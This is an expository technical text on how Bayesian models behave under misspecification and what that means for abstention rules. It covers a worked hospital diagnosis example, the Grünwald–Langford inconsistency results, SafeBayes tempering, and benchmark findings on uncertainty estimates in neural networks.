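The hospital would have this problem if its 10,000 records came from 1,000 patients, each entered ten times. The one-coin model would treat the copies as separate evidence and give a standard deviation of 0.3 points, when the actual standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.95 points. The 95% interval would contain the pseudo-true value 46% of the time. A sandwich covariance calculated by grouping the records by patient would correct the standard deviation. Müller (2013) shows in *Risk of Bayesian Inference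 in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* that replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance generally lowers the large-sample expected loss of inference about the pseudo-true value.

With 10,000 different patients, however, the sandwich correction changes nothing. If the patients arrive at random, their errors behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, so J equals V. The credible interval, 9.4% to 10.6%, is a good confidence interval for the average error rate. But a doctor with a patient from region B needs the error rate for that region, which is 42%, more than 100 posterior standard deviations above the posterior mean.

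Müller points out that the result is useful only to someone who wants to know the pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, asked when a Bayesian decision-maker should want to know it. They studied linear economic models and assumed that the decision-maker knows the data distribution exactly but allows that the model may be wrong. Within the class of priors they consider, beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats misspecification as negligible, and small changes to such a prior can undo this. The confidence intervals they propose are still centred on the pseudo-true value, but they widen as the model's measured misfit increases, even with unlimited data, whereas an ordinary posterior has no term for this misfit.

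### What the hospital loses

Suppose the hospital follows Chow's rule and refers a patient when the chance of a wrong label exceeds c = 0.15. The one-coin model puts that chance at 10% for everyone, so the hospital accepts every label. If it used the true rates, it would refer the patients in region B.

| Rule | Region A | Region B | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
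| One-coin model | accept | accept | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Chow's rule, true rates | accept | refer | 80% | 2% | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046 |

More data improve the first rule slightly. After 20 patients, there is a 32% chance that the estimated rate is above 15% by bad luck, in which case the hospital refers everyone and loses 0.15 per patient. The chance is 7% after 100 patients and less than one in a million after 1,000. The expected loss therefore falls from about 0.116 after 20 patients towards 0.10, but never below it. With a single rate for everybody, the hospital can only accept all the labels or refer all the patients. Methods that certify error rates tune the threshold on labelled data, but the hospital still has only these two options as long as the score is the same in both regions.

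Measures of epistemic uncertainty don't reveal the overconfidence. The posterior variance is close to zero. The regret that Franc and Paplham use is also close to zero, because no plausible value of θ would make the opposite label the better one. Under the model, the remaining 10% is noise, which no further data could remove.

This is an example of the problem described in *Position*, where bias is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. The one-coin model's estimate of the noise, measured by entropy, is 0.325 per patient, while the true figure, averaged over the two regions, is 0.214. The difference of 0.11 equals the divergence between the pseudo-true model and the truth. *Position* shows the same effect in a deep ensemble trained on simulated data, where one part of the input range had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. The networks missed the curve there, and the ensemble's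 estimates were high for noise and low for epistemic uncertainty. This bias came from regularisation, which restrains a network's weights during training, so it could occur even if the network was flexible enough to represent the true curve. *Position* recommends assessing bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge.

### Calibrated on average and wrong in both regions

The one-coin model is perfectly calibrated on average. It predicts a 10% error rate for every patient, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

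| Patients | Predicted error rate | Actual error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10% | 2% | 8 points too high |
| Region B | 10% | 42% | 32 points too low |
| All | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Fitting by likelihood produces this result. The value of θ that makes the data most probable is the overall share of errors, so the two differences must cancel when weighted by region size (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32). A logistic regression with an intercept matches the overall frequency in its training data for the same reason.

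Ordinary calibration averages over all inputs with the same prediction, which in the hospital means all patients. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter criterion, epistemic calibration, which groups inputs by the model's whole distribution over probabilities instead of only its mean. If a model gives two groups of patients the same mean probability but different spreads, it must be calibrated on each group separately. The one-coin model still passes, because it gives every patient the same posterior. Finding its error requires a test that groups patients by their own characteristics, such as antibiotic use.

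The model's selective risk also stays within the bound that calibration implies. At c = 0.15, no more than 15% of accepted labels should be wrong, and 10% are. A hospital that monitored only this rate would not notice that 42% of its diagnoses in region B were wrong.

In the simplest experiment of Grünwald and van Ommen's regression version, about half of the data points scatter around a flat line and the other half lie exactly on it, but the model assumes equal noise everywhere. The pseudo-true model has the right line and half the variance of the noisy points. They call it "reliable" because its predicted squared error equals its actual average squared error. But it can't be used to abstain on the noisy points, because it assigns the same noise to every point. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper shows that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors can still learn the regression curve.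 That is enough to predict the average outcome, but an abstention rule also needs the distribution of outcomes around the curve.

### Checking and enlarging the model

A Bayesian can reply that the statistician should have checked the model and enlarged it. That works in this example if the larger model gives each region its own error rate, with a uniform prior on each. After 10,000 patients, the posterior mean error rate is 2.0% in region A, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, and 42% in region B, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The hospital then accepts in A, refers in B and loses 0.046 per patient, the same as if it knew the true rates.

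A statistician could notice the difference with far fewer than 10,000 patients. Suppose the first 100 include 80 from region A, with 2 wrong labels, and 20 from region B, with 8 wrong labels. Averaged over each model's prior, the probability of these data is about 2,600 times higher under the two-rate model than under the one-coin model. A statistician who initially gave the two-rate model a 1% chance would favour it by about 26 to 1 after seeing these data.

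The statistician doesn't need to know in advance that antibiotics matter. If the patient record has 30 yes-or-no items, there are 4,525 ways to choose one, two or three of them, and the statistician can spread the prior over all the resulting models. After 200 patients with similar error rates (3 wrong out of 160, and 17 out of 40), the factor in favour of the correct split is about 800 million, which easily outweighs a prior divided among a few thousand models.

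If nothing in the record is related to antibiotic use, there is nothing to fix, because the error rate given what the hospital knows about each patient is 10% for everyone. Chow's rule would accept every label too. This reply fails when the recorded inputs identify the bad region but none of the candidate models can describe it. For example, region B might depend on a combination of five laboratory values that nobody thought to include in the models.

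### What predictive checks can detect

The standard tool for finding such gaps is the posterior predictive check. The statistician simulates many data sets from the fitted model, calculates a diagnostic number for each, and checks whether the same number in the real data looks unusual. The table shows four diagnostics for the one-coin model after 10,000 patients, assuming that half the patients are over 60 and that 25% of the older half have taken antibiotics, compared with 15% of the younger half.

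| Diagnostic | Simulated data (mean ± s.d.) | Real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among all 10,000 patients | 1,000 ± 42 | 1,000 | passes |
| Errors among 5,000 patients admitted on even dates | 500 ± 26 | 500 | passes |
| Errors among 5,000 patients over 60 | 500 ± 26 | 600 | fails |
| Errors among 2,000 patients in region B | 200 ± 15 | 840 | fails |

The check is very powerful if the statistician looks at the right group. A diagnostic that ignores the inputs has no power here, however much data there is, because the sequence of errors has the same distribution as independent flips of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

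Age is the more worrying case because the check detects a problem that the repair doesn't fix. The statistician sees too many errors among the over-60s and gives the two age groups separate rates, estimated at 12% and 8%. Both are below the 15% threshold, so the hospital still accepts every label and loses 0.10 per patient, even though the enlarged model passes the age check. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes more generally that a failed check may give little guidance on how to build a better model, beyond comparing candidates already proposed.

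The usual check also has a statistical flaw, which the first row of the table illustrates. The statistician fitted θ to the total number of errors and then tested the model on the same total, so the model would have passed whatever the total was. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) attributes the conservatism of posterior predictive checks to this double use of the data. The p-values from these checks tend to stay away from 0 and 1, so the checks miss misspecification.

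A holdout check fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that its p-values are calibrated under standard regularity conditions. But *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) warns that fitting the model to less data can reduce the power to detect misspecification. *Calibrated Model Criticism* proves that with a single split, the probability of detecting a wrong model may not approach one as the data grow without limit, and proposes a divided version that overcomes this. The hospital has enough patients for a holdout check, and the errors in region B would still stand out. But someone would still have to think of counting them, because the even-date check would pass on held-out patients too.

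McLatchie and colleagues propose changing the posterior itself. Their "predictively oriented" posterior scores the average of all the parameter values' predictions, whereas an ordinary posterior averages the scores of their separate predictions. If different values explain different parts of the data, it can keep weight on several of them instead of collapsing onto one. They show that it converges to the best-predicting average of models in the class. This would not be enough for the hospital, because every value of θ in the one-coin model gives regions A and B the same error rate, and so does every average of them. The best such average gives an error rate of 10% in both regions, so the hospital would still accept every label.

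## When Bayesian classification fails to converge, and how tempering repairs it

The one-coin model has a single parameter, so its posterior at least finds the best available value, but a posterior over an infinite list of classifiers may never find the best one. Grünwald and Langford published an example in 2004 and a longer, corrected version in 2007. In one case, the best classifier errs on 20% of patients and can have a prior probability close to 1. Yet the classifier with the highest posterior probability still errs on 30%, however much data arrives.

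### Turning classifiers into probabilities

Suppose the hospital has an endless list of classifiers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, and wants to learn which is best. To compare them by Bayes' rule, Grünwald and Langford give each classifier its own one-coin model with an error rate θ:

$$p(y\mid x,c,\theta)=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } c(x)\neq y\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } c(x)=y.\end{cases}$$

The prior on θ can be uniform between 0 and 1/2. If a classifier errs on a fraction e of m training examples, the best-fitting θ is e, and the labels then cost

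$$-\log_2 p(\text{labels})=m\,H(e),\qquad H(e)=e\log_2\tfrac1e+(1-e)\log_2\tfrac1{1-e}.$$

Each bit of log loss halves the probability. A classifier that makes no errors has zero log loss, and one that does no better than a coin flip has a log loss of one bit per example. Fewer errors always mean a higher likelihood, so the conversion looks reasonable.

The prior over classifiers has to fall slowly along the list, so that −log₂ of the k-th classifier's prior probability is about log₂ k. One such prior divides the list into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, gives the a-th block a total probability proportional to 1/(a(a + 1)), and splits that probability equally among the classifiers in the block.

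### How a bad classifier wins

Suppose the best classifier, c₀, has error rate μ = 0.2, and each of the others has error rate μ′ = 0.3. A fraction 2μ′ of the patients, or 60%, are hard, and the rest are easy. On a hard patient, each of the other classifiers is right with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. On an easy patient, they are all right. The best classifier errs on 20% of the patients in each group.

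With 1,000 training examples, about 600 are hard. A given bad classifier is right on all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so among the first 2⁶⁰⁰ bad classifiers there should be about one that fits every example. Specifying its place in the list takes 600 bits, and encoding the labels then takes none. Specifying the best classifier takes almost no bits, but because it makes 200 errors, encoding the labels takes 1,000 × H(0.2) = 722 bits. The total for the bad classifier is therefore 122 bits shorter. Smaller terms, from the prior and from averaging over θ, reduce the difference to about 100 bits, which still gives posterior odds of about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the bad classifier.

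In general, the bad classifier needs 2μ′m bits and the good one needs mH(μ), so the bad one wins if 2μ′ is less than H(μ). Both totals grow in proportion to m, so more data only widen the gap. The current winner has an even chance of misclassifying each new hard patient, but when it does, another bad classifier further down the list fits everything seen so far. The winner keeps changing, and its error rate stays at 30%.

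Grünwald and Langford prove that such a problem exists for every μ between 0 and 1/2 and every μ′ from μ up to, but not including, H(μ)/2. For all large m, the most probable classifier has an error rate of μ′ with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−2√m). The same holds for a common form of the minimum description length method, which picks the classifier that minimizes the combined description length of the classifier and the labels. When μ = 0.2, the gap between μ′ and μ can come arbitrarily close to its upper limit of 0.161.

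The best classifier in this construction is not the best possible rule, because the other classifiers contain information that it does not use. The theorem also covers a variant in which c₀ is the best possible rule. In that variant, c₀ is always right on easy patients and wrong on a third of the hard ones, so the model is wrong only in assuming one noise rate for everybody, as the hospital's statistician did with regions A and B.

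If a Bayesian learner predicts each label from all the earlier examples, its long-run share of mistakes is at most H(μ), the binary entropy of the best classifier's error rate μ. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, it gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. Its total log loss can exceed the best classifier's by only a small amount, which limits the number of mistakes. At μ = 0.2 the bound is 72%, which is too weak to be useful. It is better than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin only if μ is below 11%.

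A simple learner avoids the problem with the same prior. It picks the classifier that minimises an upper bound on its error rate, known as the Occam's razor bound:

$$\hat e(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln m}{2m}},$$

where ê(c) is the training error rate and P(c) the prior probability. For the bad classifier that fits everything, this is 0 + 0.46. For the best one, with a prior probability of 1/2, it is 0.20 + 0.06, so the learner picks the best one. Grünwald and Langford prove that its error rate converges to the lowest in the class for every data distribution and every prior that gives each classifier some weight.

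The failure can occur only if the class of classifiers has infinite VC dimension, meaning that for every n there are n inputs that the class can label in every possible way. According to the analysis, a finite list of classifiers causes trouble only while there are fewer examples than the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is about 20 for a million classifiers.

### One classifier or the whole posterior

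Full Bayesian classification averages over all the classifiers instead of picking one. The 2004 paper claimed nearly the same gap for this average. After Marcus Hutter found an error in an earlier version of the theorem, Grünwald and Langford proved a smaller gap with a different construction. At μ = 0.2, the average's error rate can come close to 25.9%. Grünwald and Langford strongly suspect that the larger gap also holds, but they haven't proved it.

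In the new construction, 40% of patients are hard, and on these every classifier, including the best, is right half the time. On easy patients, the best classifier is always right, but the bad ones all make the same mistake about 10% of the time, so averaging them can't remove it.

Grünwald and Langford don't study abstention, but we can infer from their constructions how a classifier with a reject option would behave. In the first construction, the most probable classifier has made no errors on 1,000 examples, so its estimated error rate is about 0.1%. At any realistic rejection cost, it would label every patient instead of abstaining, and 30% of its labels would be wrong.

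The full average would behave very differently. Under the block prior, each later block contains twice as many classifiers that fit the data, each with about half the prior probability. The posterior therefore spreads over a huge number of them, and a single one typically has less than 1% of the weight. They all agree on a new easy patient. On a new hard patient they split almost evenly, so the predicted probability of either label is close to one half and Chow's rule abstains. At c = 0.25 the results would be:

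| Classifier | Predicted error, easy patients | Predicted error, hard patients | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Full posterior average | below 1% | about 50% | 40% | about 0% | 0.15 |
| Best in the class, c₀ | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0.20 |

The posterior average does better than the best single classifier, because the hard patients can be identified by the bad classifiers' disagreement about them. In the second construction, the average would accept the easy patients and misclassify about 10% of them, whereas the best classifier misclassifies none of them. Its loss would still be lower, at about 0.16 compared with 0.20 for the best classifier with a single noise rate. The failure to converge therefore ruins an abstention rule that relies on one classifier but does much less harm to one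 that uses the whole posterior, at least when the bad classifiers make independent errors on hard cases.

### The same failure in regression

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for this failure in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, mentioned earlier, the model assumes equal noise at every point, but about 50 of the 100 data points are at the origin, exactly on the true curve, which is a flat line at zero. The Bayesian averages over polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50. Degree 0 is enough to represent the true curve, and it has substantial prior probability.

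The standard posterior overfits. It puts most of its weight on high-degree polynomials, and the average curve swings away from zero at most inputs other than the origin. The same method does very well when trained only on the noisy points, for which the equal-noise assumption is correct, so the overfitting comes from the other points, about fifty of them, which lie exactly on the right curve.

The main experiments replace the polynomials with 50 or 100 separate inputs, only four of which matter. With 50 inputs, averaged over 30 runs, the squared error of standard Bayes was about three times the lowest achievable until it had seen about 100 data points. With 100 inputs, it needed much more data to recover. When the noise was equal everywhere, the extra inputs did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen take these results as strong evidence that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never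 recover, but acknowledge that finite experiments can't prove it.

They attribute the failure to what they call hypercompression, in which the averaged prediction gets a better logarithmic score than the best single model, although the models in the average are mostly much worse. In the polynomial experiment, the averaged prediction has a very small variance at the origin, where half of the data lie, and the gain there outweighs the loss from a wrong curve elsewhere. If the model and prior were correct, the average would beat the true parameter by K or more units of log score with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. In one run, the average led the best model by so much after about 90 data points that this bound was below e⁻³⁰.

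For abstention, this posterior would rank inputs correctly but underestimate the error. It predicts the least variance at the origin, where there is no noise. At other inputs, the pseudo-true model's variance is only half the real noise variance, and the posterior's predicted variance is, on average, slightly lower still. Its fitted curve is also inaccurate. A rule that abstained when the predicted squared error exceeded a fixed limit would therefore accept too many noisy points.

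### Objections

After several people told them that their learning problem was unnatural, Grünwald and Langford agreed that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but argued that related problems may occur in more practical settings. The regression experiments give this some support, since the failure persists on a smaller scale when the easy points have a little noise and lie away from the origin. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite de Heide (2016), who found several real data sets on which their repaired method substantially outperforms standard Bayes. But they describe their main experiment as "evilly chosen", and none of this shows how common the problem is.

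Bayesian learning can fail under a range of priors. Rissanen's universal prior for the integers, a standard choice in the description-length literature, decreases slowly enough for the theorem to apply. If the prior decreases faster, as 1/kᵈ with d above 1, the proof still works for μ′ below H(μ)/(2d). With d = 2, the proof no longer covers the example at μ = 0.2, but the error rate can still double at μ = 0.01. The failure can occur even when the prior is correct in the sense that the best classifier is drawn from it. Grünwald and Langford describe a procedure that makes this random draw and then builds a learning problem on which Bayesian learning fails, whichever classifier is drawn.

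A Bayesian may also object that Bayes' rule was never meant for wrong models. Grünwald and Langford reply that people routinely use it for classification with wrong models, because they often don't know how the noise depends on the inputs. Grünwald and Langford asked three Bayesians how to handle this set of classifiers, and all three proposed the same conversion with one noise rate. That is a tiny sample, and the conversion is more common for classifiers that output scores than for ones that output only labels. For decision trees, statisticians usually give each leaf its own noise rate, which avoids the problem but requires a much larger class.

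Another possible repair is to allow every weighted average of the models as a candidate. Grünwald and Langford show with three classifiers that this can increase the error rate. For each patient, one classifier picked at random is right, and the other two give the same label, which is right half the time. Each classifier is therefore wrong for a third of patients. The average closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence weights the three equally, so it follows the majority and is wrong whenever they disagree, which happens for half of the patients.

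With a reject option, this average can look much better or just as bad, depending on the rejection cost c. When the vote splits, the average gives the majority label a probability of 2/3. At c = 0.2, Chow's rule would abstain on all patients with split votes and make no errors on the rest. At c = 0.4, it would classify all the split-vote patients, with a predicted error rate of 33% and an actual one of 100%.

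### Tempering and SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen propose to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior, also called a generalised or power posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

$$p(\theta\mid D,\eta)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{\eta}.$$

At η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Setting η = 0.5 gives 1,000 examples the weight of 500. Values above 1 give the "cold posteriors" that some researchers use with neural networks.

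This is enough to reverse the result in the first classification example. Encoding the labels with the best classifier now takes 361 bits instead of 722, while the bad classifier that fits everything still needs 600 bits to encode its place in the list. Bad classifiers that fit only some of the hard examples need at least about 410 bits, so the best classifier needs the fewest. In the polynomial experiment, a rate of about 0.4 repaired the overfitting.

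The right rate depends on the unknown truth. One could choose it as a Bayesian would choose any other parameter, by how well the averaged prediction fits the data, but in the experiments this picked rates too close to 1. The averaged prediction scores well because of hypercompression, so its score doesn't reveal the problem. SafeBayes scores the models separately instead:

1. Take a grid of learning rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
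2. For each rate, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from all the earlier points.
3. Score the next point by the average log loss of the models in that posterior, each predicting on its own.
4. Choose the rate with the lowest total.

Suppose two equally weighted models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the observed label. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 1 bit. The models' individual losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. The extra 0.74 bits are a penalty for disagreement, which disappears if the models make the same prediction. SafeBayes therefore tends to choose a lower learning rate when the ordinary posterior keeps averaging over models that disagree. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single model at the posterior mean of the parameters.

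In the main experiments, both versions of SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and nearly as well when it was right. The theory is less complete. An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees convergence to the pseudo-true model if the prior gives enough weight to models near it and the ratio between any two models' densities is bounded. The second condition fails for ordinary regression with normal noise. The theorem also covers an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes, not the final posterior. In *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, Grünwald and van Ommen say that relying on SafeBayes beyond the proven cases "requires a leap of faith". They also note that the chosen rate depends on the order of the data.

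### What tempering does for abstention

Even when SafeBayes works as intended, it finds the pseudo-true model, which in the polynomial experiment can't be used to abstain on the noisy points. In the first classification example, tempering would replace the full posterior average with the best single classifier. That would lower the error rate without abstention from about 30% to 20%, but at c = 0.25 it would raise the loss with abstention from 0.15 to 0.20. The loss would rise because the full average abstains based on disagreement between classifiers, which SafeBayes penalises.

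For the hospital's one-coin model, a rate of 0.4 makes 10,000 patients count as 4,000. The standard deviation of the estimated error rate rises from 0.3 to about 0.5 percentage points, but the estimate stays at 10% in both regions, so the hospital still accepts every label at c = 0.15.

Much of the work on tempering from 2025 and 2026 aims instead to make a 95% credible interval contain the pseudo-true parameter in 95% of repeated samples. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) chooses the learning rate for this purpose with a fast bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by reweighting the data at random. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for a rate that tends to reduce overconfidence in simulations. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in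 Gaussian linear models with known variance, the p-value of the check it studies is the same at every learning rate, so it can't be used to choose the rate.

A single rate also can't correct every parameter at once. Jewson notes that it can't in general reproduce the sandwich covariance. In one simulation in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026), with 500 observations and a calibrated rate, the 95% intervals contained two parameters in 94% and 95% of samples, but the third in only 89%. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) shifts and rescales draws from the posterior instead of tuning the rate, and proves that in large samples the corrected draws have the right distribution whatever the rate.

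These corrections improve statements about the pseudo-true parameter, but Chow's rule needs the error probability for each patient. Methods that choose the learning rate on held-out data come closer to meeting that need. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes choosing the rate to maximise any utility on such data, and mentions a classification study that minimised squared error on held-out labels. A hospital could instead choose the rate using a loss of 1 for a wrong label and c for a referral. But with the one-coin model, it would still have to treat both regions alike.

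## Bayesian abstention in neural networks: the experimental record

The hospital's one-coin model had an exact posterior, so its bad decisions could only come from errors in the model. A neural network's model is surely wrong in some respect too, but its posterior is also approximate, so the network could abstain on the wrong inputs even if the model were correct. Most experiments measure the combined effect of these two errors, and only a few can separate them.

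### A benchmark with many labels per image

Most test sets have one label per image, which shows whether a prediction was right but not how probable an error was. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used images many people had labelled. Their main test set, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and they treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. If 90% of people call an image a cat and 10% a dog, a network that predicts "dog" has a 90% risk of error. The best prediction, "cat", has a 10% risk, so the network's regret is 80 percentage points.

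They compared fourteen uncertainty methods, mostly on the same network design. They sorted the test images by each method's uncertainty score and calculated the selective risk at every acceptance rate. They rescaled the area under this curve so that 0 means the best possible order and 1 means a random one, and did the same for regret. The table shows results for six of the methods, averaged over three training runs. The error columns use 0/1 loss and the regret columns use log loss.

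| Method | Accuracy | Error order, total score | Error order, epistemic score | Regret order, epistemic score | Regret area before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 90.3% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SWAG | 90.0% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Mean-field variational | 89.1% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
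| Dropout at 10% | 94.9% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

SWAG, mean-field variational inference and the Laplace method all approximate the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian. SWAG fits the Gaussian to weights from late in training, the variational method treats every weight as independent, and the Laplace method covers only the last layer. An evidential network learns to output a distribution over label probabilities and has no posterior over weights.

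Total uncertainty was a better score for abstaining than epistemic uncertainty. It ranked errors at least as well for all fourteen methods, and the epistemic ranking was nearly random for dropout and Laplace. Ties in the epistemic scores probably explain this. Under 0/1 loss, the estimated regret is exactly zero whenever all the sampled networks predict the same label, and networks that differ only around the last layer rarely predict different labels.

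The methods that ranked their errors best also had the highest error rates, about 10% compared with 4% for the ensemble. Rescaling removes this difference, so the rescaled areas measure the quality of the uncertainty score, not of the whole classifier. The evidential network ranked first for regret ordering, but its regret area before rescaling was six times the ensemble's. A hospital choosing a system should compare the selective risks without rescaling.

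On CIFAR-10H, ranking the methods by error and by regret gave almost the same order under log loss, with a correlation of 0.96. About 69% of the networks' risk there was regret, so high-risk images were mostly high-regret images. This agreement can disappear when networks learn from the full distribution of human labels instead of one label per image. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation then fell to 0.25. A method's ability to detect images from a foreign data set poorly predicted its regret ranking on CIFAR-10H, with correlations of 0.18 for similar foreign images and 0.04 for very different ones.

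The benchmark doesn't measure how much of the regret comes from a wrong model. It compares each network with the best possible rule, whether or not any network in the class could represent that rule, so the regret combines limits of the class, imperfect training and lack of data. In a further experiment, the average log-loss regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 training labels to 0.59 with 10,000, and a network trained on 45,000 images reached 0.34. Most of the regret at 2,000 labels therefore came from a lack of data. The remaining 0.34 could come from any of the three causes.

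### The best score for two limits

Paplhám and colleagues also proved which score is best when a user limits both selective risk and selective regret. Let A be the true aleatoric risk of an input, E the true regret, and T = A + E the total risk. Suppose a hospital wants to accept as many patients as possible within both limits. In the optimisation, the limit on risk gets a weight a and the limit on regret a weight b, neither of them negative. The best rule accepts a patient if aT + bE is below a threshold. Substituting A + E for T and dividing by 2a + b gives

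$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E\le\tau,\qquad \lambda=\frac{a+b}{2a+b},\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1.$$

If only the limit on risk matters, λ is 1/2 and the rule orders patients by total risk, as Chow's rule does. If only the limit on regret matters, λ is 1. The theorem assumes that average risk and regret are finite and that the score has a continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

Their example has two images. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so under log loss A is 0.69 and E is 0. Everyone calls the second a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60. Ordinary selective prediction rejects the ambiguous image first, but the rule rejects the misjudged one first once λ exceeds about 0.54.

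The theorem holds whether or not the model is right, because A and E are the true quantities. A network has only estimates of them, and current estimates are too poor for the theorem to help much. For each method, Paplhám and colleagues used the test data to choose the best weighted sum of its two estimates. On CIFAR-10H, this brought the typical method only 6% closer to the optimal trade-offs than its best single score did. On the two data sets where total risk and regret clearly differed, the improvements were 4% and 9%.

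### A good order and accurate numbers

The rescaled areas depend only on the order of the inputs. A score can order inputs perfectly and have the wrong numbers, or have calibrated numbers and a bad order. Take four equally large groups of patients and two models that predict the chance of a wrong diagnosis:

| Group | True error rate | Overconfident model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
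| 2 | 10% | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 24% | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% | 23.5% |

With c = 0.2 and the true rates, the hospital would accept groups 1 and 2 and lose 0.13 per patient. The overconfident model accepts everyone and loses 0.20, but tuning its threshold reduces its loss to 0.13.

The other model is calibrated on average, because the error rate is 17% across groups 2 and 3 and 23.5% across groups 1 and 4. It accepts groups 2 and 3, its selective risk is 17% as predicted, and its loss is 0.185. No threshold gives a lower loss, because the model can't distinguish the safest patients from the most dangerous ones.

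Rabanser and Papernot found the same difference in real networks in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. They tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This never changes how inputs rank by confidence when there are two labels, and rarely does when there are more. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but hardly improved selective prediction. Averaging five networks improved both calibration and selective prediction.

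A further test examined whether a network's internal features contained information about its errors that its confidence score missed. A small second network learned to predict the first network's mistakes from those features. As training on CIFAR-100 went on, the second network became much better at this than ordinary softmax confidence, but almost no better than the ensemble's confidence.

### How much comes from the model class?

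Rabanser and Papernot also broke down the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong one. Their upper bound on the gap is the sum of label noise, limits of the model class, poor ordering of predictions, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. They don't assign a percentage to each, and they warn that the causes interact. For example, a larger network often makes better predictions and also orders them better.

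The percentages can't be derived from the bound either. With two labels, its term for the model class is the average difference between the probability that the prediction is right and the probability of label 1. If label 1 has a probability of 10%, predicting label 0 is optimal, yet the term is 0.8. Replacing the term with the prediction's extra error compared with the best label would correct this. However, label noise and the corrected term would then add up to the whole selective risk, so adding a term for poor ordering would count the same errors twice.

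In their simulation with two interlocking crescents of points, logistic regression had a larger gap than a small neural network. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary, so its model class clearly omits the true one. They also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 60% to 75% and reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082.

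For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The paper attributes this to label noise. But it sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the "noisy" quarter may include questions with clear answers that were too hard for the models.

### What the spread of an ensemble leaves out

*Position*, whose simulation showed a deep ensemble mistaking its own bias for noise, also tested whether ensembles measure the rest of their uncertainty correctly. If D is the training set and γ stands for random choices during training, such as the starting weights, the variance of a prediction ŷ splits into two parts:

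$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y\mid D]\big).$$

An ordinary deep ensemble trains all its networks on the same data, so the spread of their predictions reflects only the variation due to γ, the randomness in training. Suppose predictions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between training runs and 4 between data sets. The total standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5 points, but the standard deviation within the ensemble is only 3.

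To measure both parts, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman drew 20 data sets from a known process and trained 10 networks on each. As expected, an ensemble of 10 networks gave a smaller variance than this reference. The other methods they tested, including Bayesian ones, also generally underestimated the reference variance. Training each network on a resampled version of the data should capture some of the missing variance, but the total was still too low.

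The missing variance comes from the approximation, and training on more data sets could reduce it. But bias shifts all the predictions together, so their spread doesn't show it, and none of the methods included it in their epistemic estimates. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

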